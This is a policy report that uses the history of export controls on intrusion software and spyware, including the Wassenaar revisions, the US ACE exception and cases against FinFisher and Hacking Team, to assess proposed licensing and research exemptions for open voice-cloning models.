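Estimates of the work involved in an export license application varied widely. BIS estimated that the form would take 58 minutes. Microsoft expected six to ten hours of preparation and about 30 days for approval. Symantec cited an average lead time of six months to develop an application. Microsoft also said it handles more than 1,000 typical outside reports of flaws a year. If each report needed one application, preparing them would take 6,000 to 10,000 hours, or a year's work for three to five people. Microsoft could afford that, but the 30-day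 wait would do more damage because attackers may already be using the flaw.

These companies had a strong incentive to give high estimates, and the broad licences BIS had in mind would have reduced the numbers. But BIS had not written those licences, so nobody could rely on them.

Few of the objectors wanted spyware left unregulated. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the proposal a disaster and complained that it went further than the British version (EFF 2015). Two months later it signed the joint submission by Anderson, Human Rights Watch and others, which asked for a narrower rule. In an earlier report for Access Now, another digital-rights group, Anderson had found the 2013 entries narrowly tailored to products with no purpose except surveillance.

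The joint submission's most useful idea was to restore the mass-market exception. Spyware companies sell to a small number of governments at high prices, and their products depend on secrecy and continued vendor support. Testing tools such as Metasploit and its commercial rivals are sold or given away much more widely. The exception would therefore free testing tools from the controls but not spyware. The groups also asked BIS for guidance on how exporters should check their customers, and for regular reviews of the rule once it took effect.

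A mass-market exception would not work for voice cloning, because fraudsters use the same cheap, widely available products as everyone else. It would exempt the tools a rule against fraud was meant to restrict.

Symantec, Microsoft, VMware and the industry's trade association asked the government to renegotiate the text of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Microsoft accepted that well-tailored export controls might be part of the answer to spyware, while VMware's witness doubted that they were the right tool at all.

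### The official answers and the hearing

Wolf explained that BIS published its answers to frequent questions during the comment period because officials hoped for more focused comments. They had learned from the early questions that security specialists and export officials read the same words differently.

The answers eased some worries but not others. Bratus pointed out that the exemption for published material did not cover the paid training courses that fund many security conferences, because the trainers don't publish their materials. A foreign student in the room would make such a course a deemed export. His laboratory, which had many foreign graduate students, could not rely on the exemption either, because it worked with manufacturers under confidentiality agreements.

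Answers on a website also don't change the text of the law. British authorities issued similar notes in 2015, and iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* reported that the notes were not legally binding and that exporters were told to get their own legal advice. Researchers working alone can rarely afford legal advice.

At the hearing on 12 January 2016, members of Congress asked how the government had agreed to the text. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, said that negotiators had meant to control suites of software built to operate inside a system without its owner's knowledge, and that the industry's reaction had surprised them. Commerce had shown the original idea to a committee of industry volunteers, who raised no objection. But Cheri McGuire of Symantec said that, as far as her company knew, no cybersecurity firm sat on the committee, and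 that the wording the committee saw was not the wording Wassenaar adopted. A government drafting a voice-cloning rule could repeat this mistake by consulting large technology companies but not anyone who builds speech detectors.

The State Department's best argument was that 31 other members had already put the control into law, and most had had it in place for over a year "without apparent controversy". Iain Mulholland of VMware replied that those countries didn't have much of a security industry to harm. That seems too dismissive of Britain, Germany and Japan. A better explanation may be that the European Union has a standing authorisation for most dual-use exports to close partners such as the United States and Japan, so the same control caused much less paperwork there.

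Mulholland argued that an American exemption would not be enough. In one recent case, a researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch company, reported a flaw to VMware staff in the United States and Canada, and a team in India wrote the fix. An American exemption would cover what VMware sent out but not the researcher's report.

The administration came to share this view within weeks. On 29 February 2016, James Langevin, a Democratic congressman, welcomed its decision to renegotiate the controls (Langevin, 2016, *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*). He had helped organise a letter from 125 House members against the proposal.

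### Which harms happened

Most of the testimony predicted what the rule would do. The documented cases are fewer, and they come from countries that had already adopted the 2013 text, since the US proposal never took effect.

The clearest example involves Pwn2Own, a contest sponsored by Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, in which researchers win prizes for breaking into popular products and the sponsor passes the flaws to the manufacturers. In September 2015 Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference hosting that autumn's mobile contest in Tokyo, announced that HP would not take part because of Japan's version of the controls (Ruiu 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). An HP manager told Threatpost that the company had found no quick and easy way to get licences while researchers handed over flaws in real time. Canada's version had been much clearer, and HP planned to return to the Vancouver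 contest the next spring.

HP withdrew from a contest at a conference in Japan, but Ruiu said the contest would go on while he looked for new sponsors. He also said that HP had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, a figure the company would not confirm. Microsoft later told Congress, incorrectly, that the conference had been cancelled.

The Tokyo contest recovered before the Wassenaar members revised the entry. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced the next edition, with more than $500,000 in prizes, for 1 and 2 November 2017, a month before the revision. The Zero Day Initiative belonged to a different company by then, which may have judged the risk differently. Still, lawyers and officials seem to have been able to find a workable procedure under the old wording, given two years and a large sponsor.

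The only harm at the Vancouver contest in March 2015 was extra work for the entrants. The organisers told them to consult lawyers about export rules, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*.

Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, wrote his dissertation on ways around EMET, a free Microsoft tool that made exploits harder to run. He published it in mid-2015 without the pages that described his exploits. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) quotes the university's ethics review, which judged publication too risky because someone might use the exploits to attack a company. Threatpost noted that open publication would not have broken the export rules, so the ethics board, rather than the rules, kept those pages out.

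Export control did affect Willcox's other option, sharing the exploits privately with EMET specialists abroad. He believed he needed a licence for that and chose not to risk it. He asked the British tax authority, which enforces the controls, but it referred him to another department without giving him an answer on his case.

Symantec also told Congress that it was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what the local version of the rule required. It named neither the product nor the country, so the claim is hard to assess.

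None of these accounts identifies a flaw report that export controls delayed or prevented, though the predictions were specific. SC Media warned that an American researcher would need a licence before telling a foreign company about a flaw in its software. RCE Security, a researcher's blog, pointed out that posting a flaw publicly would avoid the licence but forfeit the reward, because companies pay only researchers who come to them first. That mattered to people who live on such rewards. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the company alone had paid out more than $4 million.

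VMware's figures suggest that researchers kept reporting flaws under the export controls. More than half of the flaws reported to the company in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries, most of which had the controls in force by then. Perhaps the researchers had never heard of the controls, or their governments interpreted them narrowly.

Researchers who stay silent because of a rule would leave no record of it. The best recent evidence on such effects concerns anti-hacking laws, not export controls. Lawfare noted how little empirical work existed on the practical effects of even those laws, and *Above the Parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the first study based on researchers' own accounts of legal risk. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of export controls. A government that restricts voice models could measure the effect on speech researchers by surveying them before the rule takes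 effect and again a year later.

### The revision of December 2017

The members failed to agree on the American request at their December 2016 meeting, but a year later they settled most of it by making three changes.

The revised entry covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, as well as its generation and delivery. The phrase "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with". An antivirus company's sandbox doesn't command the captured virus on anyone's behalf, so most sandboxes now fall outside the entry. The change did little to exempt the automatic exploit generators that Bratus had described, because "generation" stayed in the text. Penetration-testing frameworks also remained covered.

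The amended international controls excluded software updates if the update runs only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, and the updated program is neither intrusion software nor a controlled tool for it. This change finally added the owner's consent to the international text, but only for updaters.

The most important change for researchers exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on know-how. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) described the new definitions as minor changes in wording that made a real difference.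 In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), Martijn Grooten welcomed the protection for reporting flaws and for shutting down botnets (networks of hijacked computers). He also thought it made sense for an arms-control arrangement to cover digital weapons.

The exemption depends on why the information is sent and who receives it. The sender needs no degree, employer or registration, so a teenager who reports a flaw has the same protection as Google. But the exemption covers only exchanges aimed at fixing a flaw. Willcox wanted to learn from specialists abroad who were not responsible for repairing EMET, so the 2017 text would probably not have helped him.

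### The American rule of 2021 and 2022

BIS put the revised entries into US law with an interim rule in October 2021. The rule took effect in March 2022, and BIS made further corrections that May. The controlled items still need a licence for every country except Canada, as in 2015, but a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), lets most exporters go ahead without applying.

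An exporter works through it roughly as follows:

1. ACE is unavailable for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the destinations under the strictest US restrictions.
2. Government buyers in a longer list of countries, including China and Russia, need a licence, with narrow exceptions for a few friendlier places on that list.
3. Private buyers in the countries of greatest concern also need one, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, is a deemed export, or goes to a favoured user such as a bank, an insurer or a hospital.
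4. The test of the owner's consent described earlier applies to every destination.

The government category includes people who act on a government's behalf. One company told BIS that researchers would therefore have to investigate the affiliations of everyone they worked with. BIS kept the wording, reasoning that such people could otherwise pass sensitive material to a government.

ACE handles the two concerns behind the 2013 entries better than the 2015 proposal did. It requires a licence for sales to the secret police but not to the bank in Oslo. The requirement depends on who the buyer is, which a seller of testing software usually knows.

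### One flaw report under both texts

Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds an unknown flaw in a heart monitor made by a company in Munich. She writes an exploit, notes on how it reliably gets past the monitor's defences, and a small program that builds variants of the exploit for testing. The table compares how the 2015 proposal and the current rule apply to her work.

| What she does | 2015 proposal | Present US rule |
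|---|---|---|
| Describes the flaw and its cause to the company | No licence, according to BIS's answers | No licence |
| Sends the exploit | No licence | No licence |
| Sends the notes on getting past the defences | Licence, probably refused | No licence: vulnerability disclosure |
| Sends the program that builds exploits | Licence, probably refused | Controlled, but ACE covers it |
| First shows the notes to an Indian colleague in her office | Licence, as a deemed export | Controlled, but ACE covers it |
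| Sends the program to a private Chinese firm that makes the same part | Licence, probably refused | ACE covers it if the firm will fix the flaw and doesn't act for the government |
| Sends the program to a Chinese government agency that uses the monitor | Licence, probably refused | Licence |
| Sells the notes to a broker in Berlin who resells exploits | Licence, probably refused | Licence, if she has reason to expect unauthorised use |

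Under the proposal, she would at best have filed an application for the notes and waited about a month while the monitors stayed vulnerable. Today she can write to the company in Munich the same afternoon, and its engineers can answer her in full because the EU has also adopted the 2017 changes.

The researcher still has to check the present rule, which is longer than the 2015 proposal and harder to read. A researcher who has never heard of ACE may not know that she needs it to discuss her notes with a colleague. The outcome in the broker's row depends on what the broker knew, which an enforcement officer would have to prove.

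### Why detectors of fake speech need cloning models

Banks, broadcasters and phone companies want software that can tell cloned speech from real speech. The defenders who build this software need large amounts of cloned speech.

Developers of cloned-voice detectors collect thousands of genuine recordings, produce fake ones with as many cloning systems as they can get, and train a network to tell the two apart. The network learns to recognize small traces that each system leaves, for instance in the high frequencies or in the transitions between sounds. These traces differ between systems, so a detector may miss fakes made with a system it wasn't trained on.

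Researchers test fake-speech detectors on systems that were not used to train them. ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition of the field's main competition, includes about 2,000 speakers and fakes from 32 algorithms. The organisers used eight algorithms for training, eight for tuning and the remaining 16 for the final test. They scored each detector by its equal error rate, which is its error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts fakes as often as it wrongly rejects real speech. The better of the organisers' two baseline systems had an error rate of about 29%. The best team limited to the supplied data reached 8.6%, and the best team allowed to use outside data and pre-trained speech models reached 2.6%.

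Part of that last gain came from models trained mainly on genuine speech, so it doesn't prove that more fakes are the way to improve detectors. It does show that detectors improve when their developers have more material to work with.

Detectors do much worse on fakes from the internet. In 2022 researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany collected real and fake recordings of celebrities and politicians, and found that the error rates of some published detectors rose about tenfold on them. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, includes 56.5 hours of audio. Open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower on it than on earlier benchmarks, by a standard measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real recordings. Further training on the new material improved the detectors, but they still did worse than human forensic analysts.

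ASVspoof 5 and Deepfake-Eval-2024 are older than every open-weight model in this report's table of current systems. A laboratory that wants to detect voices made with Breeze TTS 2 or S2 Pro has to collect new examples, and will need to do so again when the next model is released.

An opponent of exemptions could argue that researchers need recordings, not models. Developers could share a few hours of cloned speech and keep the weights, much as the 2013 text controlled the tools that make exploits but not the exploits themselves. Recordings are enough for some detection work. Collections such as MLAAD, whose first version drew on 54 speech models in 23 languages, let other groups train detectors without running any of those models.

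Somebody still has to produce the collection, and a fixed set of recordings can only be used to test what its makers anticipated. To learn whether a detector works over a bad phone line or for a Welsh speaker, a laboratory needs to clone chosen voices saying chosen sentences. It also needs to try to defeat its own detector, as a fraudster would, by adjusting the cloning model until the fakes go undetected. Bratus made the same argument about viruses, that researchers cannot learn enough from samples without also having the methods.

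A hosted service can supply some of this, but once it enforces consent it cannot supply clones of public figures, so the laboratory still needs models it can run itself.

### Patients and dubbing studios

People with motor neurone disease or some cancers often know in advance that they will lose their speech. Many record their voice while they can so that a device can later speak for them, a practice called voice banking. This once took hours. Apple's Personal Voice, introduced in 2023, required 150 phrases, and Apple cut that to ten in 2025. ElevenLabs gives people who have lost their voice free access to its tools.

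Some patients can no longer record a consent statement by the time they need a cloned voice. Jennifer Wexton, a congresswoman from Virginia with a degenerative brain disease, spoke on the House floor in July 2024 in a voice that ElevenLabs had cloned from recordings of her old speeches. By then she could no longer record a consent statement, and a filter that blocks politicians' voices would have blocked hers.

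These examples all rely on companies, so patients do not depend on open models for the basic service, but open models offer some additional benefits. A patient can keep one on a laptop, where it works without an internet connection and keeps working if the provider closes or raises its prices. This is a serious advantage for someone who will need the voice for life. Volunteers can also adapt an open model to a language that no company finds profitable.

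Dubbing studios need less special protection because they know the actor, have a contract and can pay for a hosted service or a licence application. Under the 2023 agreement with the American actors' union, film and television producers must get consent before using a digital replica. An exemption still matters to a studio that sends an actor's voice model to a partner in Mexico City, and to amateurs who dub their videos with clones of their own voices and so need no one else's consent.

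### A draft exemption

The hacking-tool rules offer two features worth copying. The 2017 text protects a purpose without asking for credentials, and ACE withdraws the protection from exporters who have reason to expect abuse. A draft for voice might read:

*A supplier needs no licence to give a voice-cloning model, or know-how about one, to an identified recipient who will use it to:*

1. *build or test a way to detect, trace or resist synthetic speech;*
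2. *provide a voice for a person who has lost their speech or expects to lose it, with that person's agreement or that of whoever may lawfully decide for them;*
3. *produce speech in the voice of a person who has agreed to that use; or*
4. *find a weakness in a cloning, detection or speaker-recognition system and report it to those who can fix it.*

*The exemption does not apply if the supplier has reason to know that the recipient will deceive anyone by impersonation. The supplier must keep a record of the recipient and the stated purpose for three years. The recipient need not belong to an institution.*

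If the rule keeps the general exemption for published files, this text would matter mainly for unreleased models. Without that exemption, nearly all legitimate access to the weights would depend on this text.

The next table tries it on seven invented cases.

| Case | Result under the draft | Is that right? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student in Nairobi wants a model to build a Swahili detector | Exempt | Yes | None needed |
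| A daughter rebuilds her father's voice from home videos, with his agreement | Exempt | Yes | None needed |
| A security firm phones a bank's staff in the chief executive's cloned voice, at the bank's request | Not exempt | No | Allow deception that the speaker and the tested organisation have approved |
| A fraudster says that he is building a detector | Exempt, unless something gives him away | No | Check identities |
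| A laboratory passes its copy to 20 others without asking their purpose | Exempt only for the first transfer | Partly | Make the conditions travel with the model |
| A comedian clones a president for an obvious parody | Not exempt | No | Add parody, and expect arguments about what is obvious |
| A developer posts the weights publicly "for detection research" | Not exempt | Depends on the aim of the rule | None that leaves the rule intact |

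The bank's phone test is the voice equivalent of a penetration test, and the first draft repeats the mistake of 2015 by excluding it. This is easy to fix because both the executive and the bank can give written permission. The fix doesn't protect employees who resent being tricked, but that is a matter for employment law.

No wording can stop a fraudster from lying. He can make a false declaration as easily as customers could tick the box on the hosted services Consumer Reports tested. An identity check would deter some fraudsters, but others would use stolen papers, and the supplier would then hold identity documents for thousands of honest buyers. The reason-to-know test would catch a fraudster only if he revealed his purpose, for example by asking for help with an automatic dialler.

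Detection research, in the last row, is harder to protect. Detection researchers benefit most from public release, since anyone can then test a model and check other people's results. A drafter has to choose between two flawed exemptions. One that covered public posting for research would cover every open release, because any developer can give that reason. One that covered only identified recipients would let the research continue, but only through private requests.

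### What it costs to work alone

Suppose a self-taught researcher wants 50 models for a new detector and must request each from its developer. If each request took the 6 to 10 hours that Microsoft expected a licence application to take, she would spend 300 to 500 hours on paperwork before she trained anything. The declaration in the draft would take perhaps 20 minutes per model, or about 17 hours in total, which is tolerable provided that developers answer.

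An exemption for researchers may not get them access to the models, because no developer would have to honour it. A small developer with a legal duty to keep records and watch for warning signs has little reason to answer a researcher it doesn't know, and the safest policy for its lawyers is to supply well-known universities and ignore everyone else. A government could reduce this risk by protecting suppliers who relied in good faith on a signed declaration, and by publishing a standard form so that no one needs a lawyer to write the declaration.

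Some officials would prefer to accredit laboratories. That would keep out more fraudsters, but it would also let universities decide who may do the research. Willcox belonged to a university, and its ethics board stopped his publication before export law became relevant. Many of the people who find software flaws belong to no organisation, and speech research also has hobbyists, including volunteers who adapt models to neglected languages.

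Accreditation may make sense for a few unreleased models with unusual abilities, such as live conversation in a cloned voice at very low cost. For weaker models, a declaration is better, even though it will let some fraudsters through.

Whichever version a government chooses, it could also require the developer of a restricted model to deposit several hours of cloned speech, in several languages, in a public archive. Detector builders without access to the weights could then at least train on these recordings, which a developer could produce in an afternoon.

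## Check whether the rule can be enforced

Definitions and exemptions matter only if somebody can make developers and users comply. The EU has controlled exports of spyware since the start of 2015, and its record gives drafters some idea of how far licensing can limit a trade. A voice-cloning rule would probably be harder to enforce, because spyware companies are much easier to find than people who download a model.

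### How often officials refuse a licence

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) has the most complete official figures, which cover 2024. It counts licences for cyber-surveillance items, which include phone-interception equipment as well as spyware. Of the 320 applications national authorities received that year, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for software for monitoring communications, and only 18 for intrusion software.

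In 2024 the authorities issued 293 licences for surveillance technology and refused 13, or about 4% of the cases they decided. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20, or about 6%. For all other dual-use items in 2024, they granted about 18,500 individual licences and refused 487 exports, a refusal rate of under 3%. Officials seem a little stricter with surveillance technology, but they still approve about 95% of the applications they decide.

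A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. Exporters may drop sales they expect to be refused, in which case the control works but the figures don't show it. Officials may also approve sales that the drafters of the 2013 entries wanted to stop. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know who the buyers were. The Commission reports totals, not individual buyers, and gives no separate outcome for the 18 intrusion-software applications.

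Germany looks much stricter. Its government told members of parliament in June 2019 that it had licensed no exports of intrusion software since the requirement began, according to *Illegal Spyware Exports* by GFF, a German civil-rights group that brings court cases. In 2023 another legal group, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), said this was still true. But ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* also reported that up-to-date versions of the German spyware FinSpy kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey.

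### The case against FinFisher's managers

FinSpy came from FinFisher, the Munich company whose spyware helped motivate the 2013 controls. In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of companies in its group with intentionally breaking the licensing rules. WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023) quotes the prosecutors' account at length.

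The prosecutors allege that the new licensing requirement threatened the group's survival, because it covered the monitoring software the group developed and sold. To keep serving customers outside the EU and its close partners, the managers put contracts through a company in Bulgaria without a licence, while people in Munich still ran everything. At the end of January 2015, four weeks after the requirement took effect, the group signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey with monitoring software, hardware, technical support and training. The contract named the Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the customer. No such directorate existed, and the prosecutors say the real customer was MIT, the Turkish intelligence service.

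In 2017 FinSpy turned up on a fake Turkish opposition website, disguised as an app for protesters. GFF, ECCHR and two other organisations commissioned technical analyses and filed a criminal complaint in July 2019. GFF points out that FinSpy's maker produced the version found in Turkey after export licences became mandatory in 2015, so it could not have been an old copy sold lawfully before then.

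Police searched FinFisher's offices and its managers' homes in October 2020. Prosecutors then seized the group's accounts, and FinFisher filed for insolvency in March 2022, according to ECCHR. The charges came more than a year later. *Predatorgate*, which the European digital-rights network EDRi published after a Greek court ruling in February 2026, describes FinFisher as effectively shut down but notes that none of its executives had a criminal conviction.

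The controls helped to end the company, but slowly. Campaigners, rather than licensing officials, found the evidence, and more than eight years passed between the contract and the charges. The seizure of its bank accounts hurt the company, but a developer who publishes a voice model for free may have no revenue to seize.

### Italy and Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a Milan company, sold similar spyware to police and intelligence agencies. In March 2014 campaigners asked the Italian government to use its "catch-all" power, which allows officials to require licences for items that are not on any list. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* reports that the responsible ministry agreed, on human-rights grounds, and made the company seek approval for each export. Hacking Team warned its contacts in the government and the security agencies that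 the requirement could destroy it.

After the EU-wide control on spyware took effect, Hacking Team, one of the companies that campaigners most wanted to restrain, gained more freedom to export. In April 2015 the ministry replaced its case-by-case approvals with a global authorisation, a licence that covers many sales at once. The licence let the company export to 46 countries outside the EU, according to IBTimes UK's *Italy's Hacking Team loses license to sell abroad*. Hacking Team still had to tell the ministry where its products went, and the destinations it reported included Egypt.

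In July 2015 hackers published the company's internal files, including its customer list. The ministry did not revoke the company's global export licence until the end of March 2016, two years before it was due to expire, as Security Affairs' *Italian Government revoked Hacking Team’s global export license* reported. Nobody outside the ministry knows why it did so, but many people linked the decision to the torture and murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian student, in Cairo.

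After the revocation, Hacking Team could still sell inside the EU and apply for individual licences elsewhere, and its spokesman said it still held some approvals. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware* described a company already struggling to survive after the leak, so it is difficult to say how much further harm the licence decision did.

A new owner bought Hacking Team in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs, although EDRi counts it, too, as effectively shut down. In October 2025 the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported finding Memento's Dante spyware in attacks on computers in Russia and Belarus. *Memento Labs’ alleged spyware use in Belarus and Russia* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reports that Memento's chief executive confirmed the spyware was the company's and blamed a government customer for exposing it. Kaspersky could not establish who had ordered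 the attacks, according to The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*.

The only criminal convictions of spyware executives in the EU so far were for offences that don't require proof of an unlicensed export. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, along with two colleagues and a Greek businessman, of illegally accessing information systems and breaching the confidentiality of communications. Their spyware, Predator, had targeted dozens of journalists, politicians and business people in Greece. The court sentenced each of them to eight years, suspended while they appeal, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

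### Vendors that open an office elsewhere

A few cases can't show what happened to the spyware trade as a whole. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, is the largest public attempt to map it. It lists 561 entities in 46 countries that took part in the market at some time between 1992 and 2024. The first edition, a year earlier, listed 435 in 42 countries.

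They included a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or civil-society researchers had described it as a seller, or if court records or leaks showed that it had such a product. They then searched company registers for its owners, investors, suppliers and subsidiaries. Their update added 130 entities, which breaks down as follows:

| Type of entity | Added in the second edition |
|---|---|
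| Individuals | 55 |
| Investors | 34 |
| Partners, including resellers | 18 |
| Suppliers | 10 |
| Subsidiaries | 7 |
| Vendors | 4 |
| Holding companies | 2 |

These additions are only weak evidence for Graham and colleagues' conclusion that the market is growing. Just 43 of the 130 were new in 2024, and the researchers had missed the rest the first time. Only four are companies that sell spyware. The researchers also assumed that an entity was still active in 2024 if they found no sign of either activity or closure, which would tend to make the market look more durable than it is. However, the registers in Israel, India, Mexico and several other places reveal little, so the list must leave out many firms. Ten of the newly found resellers, some in business since at least 2011, had sold the Israeli firm NSO Group's Pegasus spyware in Mexico under contracts that seem to have disguised both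 the product and its maker.

The better-supported finding, which Graham and colleagues reported in both editions, is that vendors change their names, restructure and set up in new jurisdictions. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) gives the example of QuaDream, an Israeli vendor that opened a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers once export controls restricted it. Citizen Lab had identified the foreign company as InReach, in Cyprus.

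Intellexa also had a base in Cyprus, and FinFisher's managers allegedly used Bulgaria. Both countries belong to the EU, so the same control list applied there as in Munich, but different officials were responsible for reviewing licence applications and detecting unlicensed exports. A vendor inside the EU could also sell to most European customers without an export licence. If this is the usual pattern, vendors are exploiting differences in enforcement more than gaps in the list. A voice-cloning rule that each state enforces for itself would have the same weakness.

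QuaDream's later history suggests that a determined licensing authority can still hurt a vendor. In November 2021, according to the business newspaper Calcalist, Israel cut its list of countries to which its firms could readily export cyber tools from 102 to 37. In April 2023 the Israeli press reported that QuaDream was closing. Citizen Lab and Microsoft had published research on its spyware days earlier, so licensing was again one pressure among several.

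### What the record can show without a comparison

Nobody can observe how the spyware market would have developed if the Wassenaar states had not controlled exports. It might have grown faster, and the companies that failed might have failed anyway. Relocation shows that the controls burdened some firms, because a firm wouldn't pay for a shell company in Sofia to avoid a rule that made no difference to it. But relocation doesn't show how many sales the controls prevented.

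Vendors move between countries, which spoils comparisons between countries that adopted the entries early and those that adopted them late or never. The gap of about seven years between the United States and the EU is therefore not a clean natural experiment. Suppose ten vendors work in a country with the control and ten in a country without it, and three of them leave for the uncontrolled country. A researcher who counts afterwards finds seven against thirteen and might credit the control with a large effect, even though the total is still twenty.

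Better evidence would track sales rather than companies. If authorities published the product type and destination of each sale they refused to license, researchers could check whether the customer later obtained a rival's spyware. A government that plans to restrict voice models could collect equivalent data before its rule starts by recording, for a sample of frauds, whether the caller used a cloned voice and which system produced it. Neither the FBI nor the FTC publishes that now.

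Judging by the spyware record, I think licensing raised vendors' costs and gave prosecutors something to charge them with, but the trade as a whole adapted. I would put little weight on any stronger claim that licensing worked or that it failed.

### Why a shared list falls behind

The list also changes slowly. The Wassenaar states decide by consensus, so the correction that the United States requested in March 2016 took 21 months, and Russia has since made agreement harder. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU's own list when delayed decisions had kept the international groups from controlling them.

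A control list can lag without much harm when products change slowly, as machine tools do. But the lead among open speech models changed within three months in the summer of 2026. An entry that describes this year's models precisely would be out of date before most members had put it into law, and a vaguer entry would bring back the problems of the 2013 definition. The list also wouldn't bind developers in China, which is outside the arrangement. A country could change its own rules faster, but they would bind even fewer developers.

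### Why a spyware vendor is easier to reach

The spyware company FinFisher hid who was buying and selling its software, but it had a Munich office that police could search. Open voice models lack most of what made enforcement against spyware companies possible.

| What officials could use | Spyware vendor | Open voice model |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody to order or charge | Managers at a known address | The developer before release, and anyone with a copy afterwards |
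| Records of users | Contracts and payments | Usually download counts without names |
| Dependence on updates | Constant | None for ordinary use |
| Dependence on support | Training and technical help, often under contract | Public instructions and volunteers |
| Effect of the company's closure | The product gradually stops working | Copies go on working |

The row on updates may matter most. Spyware relies on flaws in phones, and phone makers keep fixing those flaws, so a vendor has to keep finding or buying new exploits. A customer who loses contact with the vendor soon has a product that no longer infects up-to-date phones. Export officials who stop one contract therefore also stop years of later updates.

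A voice-cloning model relies on human hearing, which nobody can update. A copy saved in 2025 will produce the same voices in 2035, even if its developer has disappeared. It may become less useful as banks stop trusting voices and phone companies learn to flag synthetic speech.

In November 2023 Coqui, a small speech company, published XTTS-v2, a model that clones a voice from a six-second clip. Less than two months later Coqui announced that it was shutting down. People kept downloading the model, adapting it and building products around it, even though no company was supplying updates. FinFisher's customers lost their supplier when it went bankrupt, but Coqui's users lost only the chance to buy a commercial licence.

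### What happened when Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice

The clearest test of recalling an open voice model is VibeVoice, which Microsoft withdrew in September 2025, ten days after publishing it, because people had misused it. In its notice, Microsoft wrote that the code would stay offline until it was confident that this could no longer happen. It didn't describe the misuse there or say how common it was, so outsiders can't judge whether the withdrawal was proportionate.

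Before releasing VibeVoice, Microsoft set it to add a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to its audio. The watermark lets a checker trace a recording to the model. But anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can remove its safeguards.

Ten days was long enough for the model to spread. Volunteers kept a copy of the code and continued developing it, and others shared the weights, as Microsoft's MIT licence allowed.

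Because of that licence, websites that hosted the copies had no legal reason to delete them. A government order would have given them one, so the withdrawal shows only how little a developer can achieve alone after release. A legal ban would probably have removed the copies from the largest sites but not from the others. An American court ordered a magazine to take down the program for unlocking DVDs, but it remained easy to find on other websites for years.

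The misuse seems to have had more effect on what Microsoft published next. In December 2025 it released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model with half a billion parameters that starts producing speech almost immediately. Users get ready-made voices in encoded form and have to ask Microsoft if they want a different one. In January 2026 the company released a model that transcribes speech. Microsoft found it could publish a useful speech model without voice cloning, as NVIDIA did with Magpie-Multilingual.

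### How long a withheld model stays rare

Other developers never released their weights, including Microsoft for an earlier model, VALL-E, Meta for Voicebox and OpenAI for Voice Engine. Meta and OpenAI both cited the risk of misuse. The table compares each model with an open-weight model that does a similar job.

| Withheld model | Announced | Recording needed | Comparable open model | Published | Gap |
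|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | 3 seconds | An independent developer's version of VALL-E X, its multilingual relative | August 2023 | 7 months |
| Voicebox (Meta) | June 2023 | 2 seconds | F5-TTS, which uses a related method | October 2024 | 16 months |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | March 2024 | 15 seconds | XTTS-v2 (Coqui) | November 2023 | None: the open model came 4 months earlier |

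The gaps depend on which models count as comparable and on the starting date. I matched the first two by method. If models count as comparable when they can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, XTTS-v2 caught up with Voicebox after five months instead of 16. OpenAI said it first developed Voice Engine in late 2022, so measuring from then would give a gap of about a year instead of none.

Outsiders also can't check how close the open models came in quality, because they can't test the withheld models. The demonstrations companies publish are probably their best results. The early open versions were probably worse than the withheld models, so the table likely understates how long open models took to match them.

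Microsoft and Meta also published papers that explained how their models worked. Other researchers could start from those papers, so withholding the weights only delayed them. A company that also kept its method secret might gain more time. OpenAI revealed less about Voice Engine than Microsoft and Meta did about their models, but Coqui didn't need OpenAI's details to build its own model.

These three examples suggest that withholding a model delays public access to similar capabilities by zero to 18 months. They are too few for a forecast, and all date from a period when open speech models were improving very quickly. Mistral's decision in October 2026 to keep its newest voice model on its own servers will provide another case.

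### What delay, cost and removal can still achieve

Delaying a model's release is useful if the model would enable harm that existing tools can't. As an invented example, if publishing a model that can make live calls in a cloned voice led to 20 additional frauds a month, a seven-month delay would prevent 140 frauds and a 16-month delay would prevent 320. If a model only sounds somewhat better than Voxtral TTS, the number of additional frauds might be close to zero, and no delay would justify much paperwork.

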